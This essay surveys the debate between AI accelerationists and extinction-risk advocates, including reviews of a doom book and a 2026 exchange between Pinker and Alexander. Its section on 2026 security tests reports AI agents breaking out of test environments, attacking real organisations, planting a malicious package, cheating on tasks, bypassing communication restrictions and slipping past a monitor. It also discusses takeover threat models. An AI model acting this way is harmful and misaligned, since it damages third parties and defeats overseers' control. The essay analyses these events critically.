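Even a correct physical law would only describe what tends to happen. One commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil, and who then spends the visit explaining nitrogen mineralization. His explanation may be entirely true without giving her a reason to die.

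Verdon's better argument, which he sums up as "accelerate or die", is that people, companies and countries that don't adopt new technology lose out to those that do, so anyone who wants their values to last should keep up. This doesn't require anyone to care about entropy. It's a serious objection to one country slowing down alone, but a weaker one to countries slowing down together. If all of them would be safer at a lower speed, competition stops them from slowing down, and a treaty is the obvious remedy. Verdon told Manifold that the United States and China would secretly break any such deal. He may be right, but that depends on how well inspectors could detect cheating.

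He also says that nobody has the power to stop progress. Yet he credits e/acc with preventing heavy regulation of AI, and thinks the outcome would have been pretty bad if no one had pushed back. If a few anonymous accounts could change AI policy, their opponents can presumably change it too. Perhaps he means that people can affect only the pace of progress, but most of the dispute is about the pace.

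Verdon judges how good a civilisation is by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. In the astronomer Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation that uses P watts scores (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts and scores 0.73, while a civilisation that captured the Sun's entire output would score about 2.1. The score does not depend on who uses the energy or what they use it for, so an oppressive society could score higher than a free one if it used more energy.

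Verdon plainly doesn't want that. He told Hsu he would rather die than let a totalitarian government rule people through AI. He also said that suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics, and later said that people should avoid causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future. These are good values, but he can't have derived them from energy use. He objects to effective altruism because, he says, maximising pleasure leads to slot machines and TikTok. That's a reasonable objection to hedonism, but people who reject hedonism can still object to being killed.

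### How accelerationists describe extinction-risk advocates

Verdon told Manifold that he asks people who fear AI whether they have an anxiety disorder. He was joking, but his serious explanation is similar. He thinks "doomers" can't tolerate uncertainty and would rather lock in a future they can control than take a risk on a much better one.

He adds that their fear brings about what they're afraid of, which he calls "hyperstition", and that AI doom would become much less likely if they stopped thinking about it. His claim has some support, since worry about AI helped to inspire OpenAI and Anthropic, whose competition has since sped AI up. But those companies sped it up by building it, and ignoring how AI might fail wouldn't make it safer.

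The charge of authoritarianism has more substance. Verdon expects a successful campaign against AI to end in a world government that controls the leading laboratories, tells the public it can't be trusted with AI, and polices everyone with a computer in a basement. Yudkowsky's proposed ban, backed by the threat of airstrikes, would rely on force. But a treaty between states is not a world government, and inspectors could ignore home computers as long as the most advanced systems need enormous data centres. As training gets cheaper, though, a permanent ban would have to cover smaller and smaller computers. Supporters of a long ban need an answer to that problem, even if they don't want an authoritarian government.

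Verdon is gentler about individuals. When Hsu said that most doomers are altruists, Verdon agreed that most are and blamed their bosses, or their bosses' bosses. He called Amodei a good person who underestimates how many dishonest people would like to take over his company.

Accelerationists also accuse extinction-risk advocates of working against humanity's future. The *Notes* warn that keeping civilisation in a "static equilibrium" would be catastrophic, and Verdon says that a society which gave up on AI might have no defence against an asteroid. Asteroids large enough to kill everyone hit the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, so the chance of such an impact during a 50-year pause would be about one in two million. Most extinction-risk advocates do not want things to stay as they are. At a protest in San Francisco in July 2026, one placard read "WE WANT OUR GLORIOUS TRANSHUMANIST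 FUTURE BACK".

### Whether accelerationists care if humans survive

Liron Shapira, who argued with Verdon and bayeslord in 2023 and now hosts Doom Debates, says accelerationists dismiss the danger because a disastrous AI would be "an illegal exception" to their rule that faster technology is always better. Other critics say accelerationists don't care whether humans survive.

The founding text partly supports the second charge. Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence ...". Jezos considers himself a post-humanist and expects consciousness to move to non-biological forms before it can spread to the stars. The *Notes* also include replies to "AGI alarmists", which mostly defend AI replacing humans, on the grounds that humans would never have existed if earlier species had been able to prevent their own successors.

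The authors care whether humanity's successors are conscious. They say there is no need to worry about intelligent "zombies" because conscious minds would outcompete them. They give no evidence for this, and if they are wrong, machines could fill the galaxy and leave no conscious beings in it.

Verdon hadn't changed his mind by 2026. Hsu asked what he would say to someone who wouldn't accept any future without the human "ape body". He answered that people who stay as they are will gradually die out, others will alter their genes or merge with machines, and some machines will have no connection to humans at all. He said he was at peace with all of these paths. Other accelerationists express the same preference. One who uses the name Lumpenspace told Shapira in a 2026 debate that he was on "Team Intelligence".

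Critics are right that Verdon doesn't insist on the human species surviving in its present form, but it would be unfair to say he wants people dead. He hopes for a partnership between people and machines, wants AI to lengthen human lives, and would upload his own mind if he could. People worried about their children's safety may still find his view disturbing.

Verdon's theory is closer to the extinction argument than he admits. He told Manifold that doomers wrongly picture machines as greedy, self-interested humans, since current AI systems have almost no interest in their own survival. But he says that every system tries to maximise its own persistence, and he accepts that machines which last longer may come to want to survive. If so, the systems that spread will tend to be those that avoid being switched off, which is what extinction-risk advocates fear. Verdon expects to avoid a conflict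 by making many AIs compete and by treating them well. That might work, though competition among AIs wouldn't obviously protect people who had become the weakest competitors.

The other common accusation is that e/acc is a front for commercial interests. Verdon does have a commercial interest, since he was founding Extropic when he wrote the *Notes*, and he admits he is biased when he predicts that computers like his will drive the next boom. But this doesn't explain the stranger parts of the doctrine, such as the claim that machines may replace people. A company doesn't need to tell customers this to sell chips, and doing so would probably hurt sales.

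In *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Clarke explains the hostility toward accelerationists differently, though he would choose them over the doomers "every time". Gunpowder, the printing press and ocean-going ships all led to terrible wars or conquests. He expects AI to cause hundreds of thousands of deaths even if it eventually ends disease, and thinks accelerationists must know this. When they cheer for speed without mentioning the victims, people conclude that they don't care.

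### The debate between Verdon and Connor Leahy

Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Verdon for nearly three hours in *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, a Machine Learning Street Talk episode released on 3 February 2024. The chapter list gives a good idea of where they disagreed. The chapter on AI began an hour in and lasted five minutes, while the one on institutions and regulation lasted 36 minutes.

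Leahy began by asking whether any technology should be banned. He then asked whether somebody who valued only growth would have any reason not to use a device that could collapse the vacuum of space into a lower-energy state and destroy everything within reach. The question was slightly unfair, since a destroyed universe can't grow, but it got Verdon to acknowledge at one point that growth and free energy weren't his only ultimate values. After that, appealing to the will of the universe could no longer settle the argument, and they had to discuss risks and governments.

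Leahy and Verdon both had a low opinion of institutions. Leahy said he didn't trust existing ones to handle very powerful technology, and concluded that nobody should build it until better ones existed. Verdon thought that if institutions were that bad, they shouldn't control technology.

Leahy and Verdon also disagreed about whether spreading a technology makes it safer. Leahy asked whether the designs for an F-16 fighter should be open to everyone, and then whether an AI that could design one should be. Verdon generally thinks power is safest when many people have it, because each can defend against the others. That works if defending is about as easy as attacking. If a few people could use the same AI to start a pandemic that would take governments years to contain, giving it to everyone would be a disaster.

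The disagreement about when to stop was the hardest to resolve. Leahy argued that a civilisation that develops everything as fast as possible will eventually have an accident it can't survive. If each of 100 powerful technologies had a 1% chance of ending civilisation, the chance of surviving them all would be 37%. An accelerationist can reply that no technology has ended civilisation yet, and that people can stop when the danger is clearer. Leahy asked how anyone would know when to stop, and accused Verdon of having no plan.

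By 2026 Verdon had softened his position slightly. He told Manifold that he used to want no centralisation, but now thinks some is necessary and that AI might need light regulation. For now he prefers no regulation "until we figure out" how the technology works. Extinction-risk advocates cite the same lack of understanding as their reason not to build it.

Both men called the debate a good discussion. Verdon then accused Leahy on Twitter of grandstanding and calling for violence. Leahy had used a badly chosen example to argue that laws limiting competition ultimately rest on force.

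### The quarrel over PLZDONTKILLUS

In 2026 the argument moved to short videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, had decided there was plenty of research on how AI might escape human control but too few people to explain it. That spring the writer Aella invited applications for PLZDONTKILLUS, a free month-long residency in Berkeley for people worried about AI who wanted to make videos.

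Andreessen responded on X that the "inner party of AI doomerism" was "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money" and that its "outer party" was "young people who believe the propaganda and ruin their lives". Verdon wrote that doomers were building "UGC [user-generated content] psyop factories". He called this "evil" and predicted "mass anxiety that is more dangerous than the AI products themselves". Clarke quotes both posts and thinks most onlookers would side with Aella.

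Nearly 60 people took part that July. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, they lived rent-free and had to post at least one 15-second video a day, on almost any subject, or leave. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, paid part of the cost. "Dark money" usually means political spending by hidden donors, so the term doesn't fit MIRI's contribution.

It better fits a campaign on Andreessen's own side. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) accuses a pro-AI group, Build American AI, of promoting the industry's views through influencer posts that were not disclosed as adverts. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, but its accusation relies on a WIRED investigation. Andreessen's firm had also just finished running its own eight-week course for content creators.

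The accusation of propaganda is harder to dismiss. One participant accepted that the project met the technical definition of astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look spontaneous. The co-organiser Ronny Fernandez said he would encourage anyone who wanted to make a video against taking extinction seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one. The organisers had chosen the participants, housed them and introduced them to Yudkowsky, so they probably didn't need to tell them what to say. However, many of the videos were not about AI, and one that was drew more than 6 million views by correcting false claims about how much water data centres use, a correction the AI industry was unlikely to object to.

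Verdon's prediction that anxiety about AI would do more harm than AI itself deserves some sympathy, since he says frightened and depressed people often write to thank him for a more hopeful view. But he gave no evidence for it, and he compared the anxiety with the products people use now, when the campaigners are mainly worried about future systems.

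## How "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" describes optimists

In September 2025, ten months before the residency, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. Most of the book argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Two later chapters try to explain why so many intelligent people who build or study AI don't believe this.

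Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Companies grow AI instead of designing it, so it may end up with goals its makers never intended, much as humans invented contraception even though evolution shaped them to spread their genes. A superintelligence with strange goals would take the resources people need to live and would win any fight over them. Humanity would not get a second attempt, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, enforced by bombing data centres if necessary. Soares told Sigal Samuel that the chance of disaster was "above 95 percent". He also objected to the word "risk", which he compared to talking about "gravity risk" in a car heading for a cliff. Samuel argues in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* (2025) that the book offers a whole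 worldview.

### AI developers as alchemists

Chapter 11, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", assesses how ready AI companies are to align a superintelligence, according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 11*. Yudkowsky and Soares think the companies are hardly ready at all.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI research to alchemy, which attracted intelligent people. Isaac Newton practiced it for decades. Alchemists had proper equipment and recipes that worked, but no theory for judging which of their ambitions were hopeless or which mixtures were dangerous. Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder while looking for an elixir of life, and an early text warns of experimenters who burned their hands and faces and set fire to the house. AI companies can likewise make powerful systems without knowing why they work. A bridge engineer can list the ways a bridge might fail and calculate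 the safety margin for each, but no one can do that for the aims of a superintelligence. People in such a young field can stay optimistic for a long time because experience hasn't yet ruled out the bad ideas.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that people misjudge AI by treating it as ordinary software. *Resources for Chapter 2* says that AI breaks many assumptions that hold for other human inventions. That would be the book's answer to Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster.

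A review in Lawfare of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* compares Yudkowsky himself to the alchemists. They promised kings endless wealth and eternal life, and futurists like Yudkowsky expect much the same from AI if it goes well. The alchemy comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concerns methods rather than promises, so both comparisons could be fair.

A better objection from an optimist is that engineers built steam engines for about a century before anyone worked out the thermodynamics. Boilers exploded and killed many people, and engineers learned from the explosions. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this only works if someone survives to learn. The alchemy comparison is therefore not enough to support their argument by itself. It shows that developers are working without a theory, which is alarming only if nobody would survive the first serious mistake.

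### Plans that nobody has tested

Yudkowsky and Soares also criticise prominent people's plans for making superintelligence safe. Elon Musk wants his company xAI to build a "truth-seeking" AI, which he expects to keep humans around because they are interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact desire, for truth or anything else. They add that even if Musk could, a machine that valued truth might find better uses for the planet than keeping 8 billion people on it.

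*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* says that Musk's plan went wrong within months of the book being finished. xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that he couldn't fix the problem by rewriting the instructions, because it came from the underlying model. The episode is good evidence that developers can't control a model just by telling it what to be like. It's weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction, because xAI quickly noticed the problem and withdrew the instruction.

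Yann LeCun plans to build AI around objectives and guardrails that keep it submissive to people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that nobody knows how to install such objectives. Other researchers hope AI will solve alignment for them. The book argues that an AI clever enough to do that might already be too clever to trust, and that people who can't solve the problem may struggle to check its answer. It also argues that interpretability research, which tries to read what is happening inside a model, could reveal a bad aim without giving anyone a way to remove it.

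These are serious criticisms, but Musk's plan is easy to criticize, and plenty of safety researchers also have a low opinion of it. Many of them expect to combine several imperfect methods and refine them as AI systems improve. The book again objects that everything would have to work the first time.

### Leaded petrol and Chernobyl

Chapter 12, "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", covers how scientists, engineers and policymakers talk about the danger, according to its *Resources for Chapter 12*. It also discusses people who accept that AI could be catastrophic but think the benefits are worth the risk. The title suggests one reason people sound calm: those who are privately worried play down their concern to avoid seeming extreme, and their colleagues find this reassuring. Hinton, whose estimate of the risk falls once he allows for what others think, may be an example. But he could also just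 be modest, and adjusting towards the views of informed colleagues is often sensible.

The historical cases in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" include leaded petrol and Chernobyl. In 1924, after workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, the engineer Thomas Midgley washed his hands in the lead additive in front of reporters and breathed its vapour for a minute to show that it was safe. The year before, he had needed weeks off to recover from lead poisoning. At Chernobyl, the reactor's designers had known for years that this type of reactor could surge in power, but the operators on duty in 1986 did not. After the explosion, plant managers kept insisting that the reactor was intact.

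Midgley is a useful example because he was willing to risk his own health, while optimists sometimes argue that AI developers have families and wouldn't build something that might kill them. But anyone can list ignored warnings, and Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, answers with warnings that came to nothing, from Malthus's prediction of famine to Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. He adds that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He also acknowledges that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

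Y2K isn't the best counterexample, because programmers spent years fixing the fault before the date arrived. More importantly, neither list shows how often such warnings prove correct. Finding that out would require collecting the warnings before knowing how they turned out.

### Whether the argument needs the diagnosis

The chapters on optimists mix statements about AI with statements about the people who build it.

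| Part of the book | Claim about AI | Claim about optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Alchemy | No theory predicts which aims training will produce | Developers are hopeful because their field hasn't yet taught them how hard the problem is |
| Plans of Musk and LeCun | Nobody can give an AI an exact desire | Leaders mistake an attractive ideal for a plan |
| "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist" | None | Worried experts play down the danger |
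| Leaded petrol, Chernobyl | None | People discount hazards in their own work |

The book's claims about AI don't depend on its claims about optimists. If nobody can predict what goals a trained system will have, that's true whatever its developers are like. But the book's diagnosis of optimists assumes that its claims about AI are right. Midgley was in denial because lead is poisonous, which doctors established by studying lead. If superintelligence turned out to be easy to align, the optimists would have made no error to explain. Likewise, when Andreessen called AI safety researchers bootleggers, he assumed they were wrong about the risk.

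The diagnosis matters more to a reader who can't follow the technical argument and so relies on experts. If AI researchers' optimism comes from the immaturity of their field, their median estimate of 5% deserves less weight. But discounting it leaves the reader knowing less and doesn't justify an estimate of 95%. The field's immaturity also counts against Yudkowsky and Soares, who work in it and have no tested theory of superintelligence either.

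Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that predicting failure takes less knowledge than predicting success. A sceptic in 1600 didn't need modern chemistry to bet against the next alchemist who promised gold. That's a good reason to doubt any particular plan for alignment. But a failed alchemist usually lost little more than money, so the comparison doesn't support the book's further claim that failure would kill everyone.

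### What reviewers objected to

The book won over some people who had been less worried. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recommended it on his blog and wrote that, since he had failed to see as far ahead as its authors, "the least I can do is update". Transformer's *Book Review* accepted the book's importance but called it "a chore to read". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets aside the cultural commentary and says the only question that matters is whether the book's claim is correct.

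Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* rejects the book's thesis, or at least holds that the book hasn't proved it. The reviewer wanted extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim and found "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead. In Lawfare, Jakub Kraus objects more precisely that he thinks the thesis depends on three questions the authors don't settle and perhaps can't: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

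The title requires very high confidence on each of Kraus's questions. Suppose a reader assigns 80% probability each to alignment failing, a misaligned AI then winning, and nothing preventing this beforehand. The chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. To reach 95%, the three numbers would have to average more than 98%. Yudkowsky has long distrusted this kind of calculation, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, because people tend to set each number too low and forget that passing one stage can make the next more likely. He has a point, but it doesn't justify 98%. Even a reader who rejects the title's near-certainty and settles on 51% would have good reason to support a ban.

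Several of the most damaging objections came from people who are themselves worried about AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI what it had that better-connected safety organisations lacked. MIRI answered that it had moral clarity, whereas most people in AI safety, Alexander included, are uncertain. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier says most worried researchers are much less convinced that a single AI will suddenly become able to defeat all of humanity. Even the proponents of AI 2027, a fairly extreme forecast, expect several competing AIs to grow more capable and power-seeking over years, which would give people many chances to catch them misbehaving and take precautions.

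MIRI staff have some evidence for sudden jumps in AI ability. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out that AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professional Go players to never losing a match to the strongest within a year. But a Go program improves at one game with fixed rules, and can play against itself millions of times a day. Taking over the world would involve factories, armies and rival AIs, which would give people more time to notice.

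### Whether anyone can test the argument in time

Some critics of the book, like Andreessen before them, call its warnings unscientific. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* recommends critiques including "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The worry is that the theory fits any evidence about how AIs behave, so such evidence can't support it. Bad behavior is taken as confirmation, while good behavior may mean that the AI is too weak to rebel or is pretending.

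Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the decisive test would be the disaster itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares argues that people don't get to retry with superintelligence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, opens his review of the book with its comparison to space probes. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars before a probe lands there, and NASA seems to have lost its Mars Polar Lander to a problem it hadn't anticipated. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would be harder still, because rocket scientists at least have exact theories of how their craft will move.

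This explains why the decisive test is missing but provides no other evidence. Physicists once faced a similar fear, that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth. They could check this before switching it on because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. There is no such natural record for superintelligence, which is as much a problem for optimists who say it will be safe as for people who say it won't.

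Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an outcome can be predictable even when the route to it isn't. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. So they don't predict when or how AI will kill everyone. But people trust the ice cube prediction because they've seen ice melt many times.

Researchers can still test the earlier steps of the argument, and in 2026 several companies published evidence that bears on them.

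### Two readings of the 2026 security tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that an autonomous attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* says the models had escaped a closed test environment to cheat on a test of hacking ability. Anthropic then searched its records and disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth. The Stepback's *Rogue AI aren’t science fiction anymore* reports that Meta disclosed a similar attack and that several safety researchers said they felt some vindication.

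Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September. In all four cases, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models attacked real organisations as a result. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

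Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this mostly at face value. Its researchers then altered the evidence available to the model and reran it from points in the record. Clearer evidence that the internet was real barely changed the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight.

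Tomas Pueyo asked in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* whether people should be more scared because an AI had acted out the doomers' fears, or less scared because everyone was still alive.

On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien reviewed the summer's events in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). They describe swarms of OpenAI's agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and investigate their own mortality. For extinction-risk advocates, these events confirm the early steps of the argument, because training produced systems that pursued success in ways nobody wanted and the companies found out late. Anthropic's own findings also support their case. Its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and one of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the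 model's reasoning that nothing was real.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and now teaches at Stanford, drew the opposite conclusion the day after the OpenAI story broke. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, he pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks. Once free, the model "finished its assigned task and dutifully reported its results" rather than setting goals of its own. Kaplan infers that AIs don't want anything, and that people would be to blame if somebody used one to wipe out humanity. He still held this view in October, when Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, quoted him calling the fear that AI will rise up "complete and absolute nonsense". He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, though he takes agents more seriously.

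Kaplan is right that these were unusual conditions, and Anthropic's finding about goals supports him. A machine that secretly hated its makers would presumably have used its freedom differently. But the extinction argument doesn't require hatred or a secret plan. A system that will break into other companies to finish a task might also resist being switched off before it finishes. Kaplan's description of an obedient machine also came before some of the more troubling details. OpenAI's agents had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and The Stepback reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw agents from OpenAI and Anthropic create fake online identities.

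Both sides can cite the same evidence because the break-ins favor the book's theory and the lack of any independent goal favors the optimists'. A reader might start by giving the book's theory a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If the break-ins were twice as likely on that theory as on the optimists', the odds rise to 1 to 2, or 33%. If the lack of an independent goal was then only two-thirds as likely on the book's theory as on the optimists', the odds fall to 1 to 3, or 25%. These ratios are invented, and someone else might choose others. But a reader who considers only the break-ins will overstate the case for doom, and Kaplan considers little besides the lack of an independent goal.

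The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offer a third reading in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They regard the break-ins mainly as a security failure, and think known methods of control would have prevented what happened at Hugging Face. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Yet they think the summer's events support their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

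This is a better answer to the book than Kaplan's because it challenges the claim that the first serious failure would be the last. If AI systems fail in small ways first, engineers can learn from those failures, as they did with boilers. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that lessons from systems too weak to hide may not apply to one that can hide. Anthropic has already seen a mild form of this problem. When it tested newer models in a copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, they took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from about 80%, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so Anthropic can't be sure how they would behave in a real environment.

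## The exchange between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in 2026

In September 2026, while the break-ins were still in the news, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Alexander's site had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Pinker refused to debate but answered in writing, and they spent the autumn arguing about whether the extinction argument makes sense and whether Pinker had attacked the people who make it. Pinker calls both of them rationalists and says they agree on almost everything.

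### From "Enlightenment Now" to a refused duel

Pinker wrote *Enlightenment Now* (2018) to show that life has been getting longer, safer and richer. He thought that climate change and nuclear war seriously threatened this progress, and that AI didn't. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, his own adaptation of the passage on AI, contains many of the arguments he still uses. In June 2022 he developed one of them, about what intelligence is, in a written debate with Scott Aaronson, which Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*

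On 20 September 2026 Alexander posted on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position in public. Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) compared himself to a duellist who fires into the ground. He objected that debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs. He had taken part in only one such debate, which his side won. Malcolm Gladwell opened it by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. In the letter Pinker also apologised for any offence and restated his case.

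Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, and joked that he had proposed one because California law forbids duels. He said he really wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence.

On 23 November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) applied that question to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote for the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker notes that this is higher than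 the betting odds on Marco Rubio becoming the next Republican presidential nominee.

### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Pinker has argued since 2018 that extinction-risk advocates treat intelligence as "an all-powerful, wish-granting potion" that animals have a little of, people have more of, and AI will have still more of. He thinks intelligence is a collection of gadgets, each suited to particular problems. In the 2022 debate he defined it as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. On this view, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and a self-driving car doesn't also need to be good at babysitting.

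Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass people. He says his argument depends on nothing more philosophical than this. He also cites *g*, the statistical factor behind IQ tests, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental task to do well on others. Pinker himself has written about *g* in humans. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds, and Alexander says the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best.

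This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing. The success of general-purpose models also counts against Pinker's expectation that companies would build separate gadgets. In 2018 he knew of no project to build AGI and thought one would be "commercially dubious", although OpenAI and DeepMind were already trying to build it.

But *g* supports less than Alexander suggests. Pinker had already compared it to horsepower, which is a meaningful measure of a car but doesn't explain how the car moves. A correlation between abilities also doesn't show how high they can go. Alexander is right that nobody has a good argument for placing the ceiling just below human level, but the lack of one isn't evidence that the ceiling is far above human level.

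Pinker also argues that knowledge comes from observation and experiment, however clever the thinker. Aaronson had tested this idea in 2022 by imagining an AI that thinks exactly as Albert Einstein did, but a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. Pinker replied that Einstein was wrong about quantum physics and naive about world government, so a faster Einstein would make some of the same mistakes sooner. He added that there are so many possible theories that searching them a thousand times faster would barely help. Aaronson objected that his imaginary AI had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts in that search as well as the extra speed.

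Aaronson is right about the search, but Pinker had another objection that is harder to dismiss, which is that laboratories and clinical trials still run at their own pace. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction f of the time a research project needs, and an AI does the thinking s times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking becomes 1,000 times faster (s = 1,000), a project that is half thinking finishes about twice as fast. One that is 90% thinking finishes about 10 times as fast, and one that is 99% thinking finishes about 91 times as fast. Drug trials are closer to the low end of this range, while mathematics and hacking are closer to the high end because their experiments are computations.

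Pinker's argument therefore works well against the idea of an AI that knows everything within days of being switched on, but less well against the danger Alexander has in mind. An AI could be very dangerous if it surpassed people only at hacking, planning and persuasion. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania gives Pinker some support with the idea that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. That may be true in many fields, but a small advantage can still decide a conflict.

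### Whether a superintelligence would want power

Pinker's best-known argument is that being smart isn't the same as wanting something. He notes that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize our cattle. Like Andreessen, he traces people's urge to dominate to evolution. He argues that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which barbecue themselves for people to eat.

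Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical commentary in the novelist's voice, summarizes Alexander's answer as the belief that a machine can have goals its builders never intended. Readers of the 2022 debate made a related complaint on LessWrong. One commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* wrote that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence, the argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even if it has no lust for domination.

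Pinker and his critics both think that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence. Pinker concludes that a clever machine needn't be hostile, while extinction-risk advocates conclude that it needn't be kind. His point about evolution rules out one source of dangerous goals, but training could still produce them. An unintended goal isn't necessarily lethal, though. Claude did real damage in the summer's tests, yet Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task. Alexander's answer shows that Pinker can't dismiss the danger on principle, but it doesn't establish a one-in-three chance of extinction.

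The two men also disagree about whether an AI could suffer. By Robbins's account, Alexander cites a "pain vector" inside AI models and compares sceptics to the surgeons who once operated on infants without anaesthesia, while Pinker calls concern for a machine's suffering "depraved". Pinker used to sound more open to machine consciousness. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) wrote that if a robot built to monitor itself asked, unprompted, why it had subjective experiences, he would take seriously the idea that any sufficiently complex system of this sort has them. A chatbot trained on millions of human conversations can't easily pass that test, because it might only be repeating a question from its training data.

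### Whether people would make such basic mistakes

In a thought experiment that Nick Bostrom made famous, somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it turns everything into paperclips, including people. Pinker calls stories like this "self-refuting" because they assume that humans brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would put it in charge of the universe without testing it, and that an AI able to rewire brains couldn't work out what its instructions meant. He says robots respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in television comedies.

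Pinker was right about language. Current chatbots handle such requests easily, and some early warnings did make the danger sound like a simple misunderstanding. But using this point against Alexander ignores Pinker's own distinction between thinking and wanting. A con artist understands his victims' wishes, and an AI could likewise know exactly what its developers meant and still pursue something else that training had rewarded.

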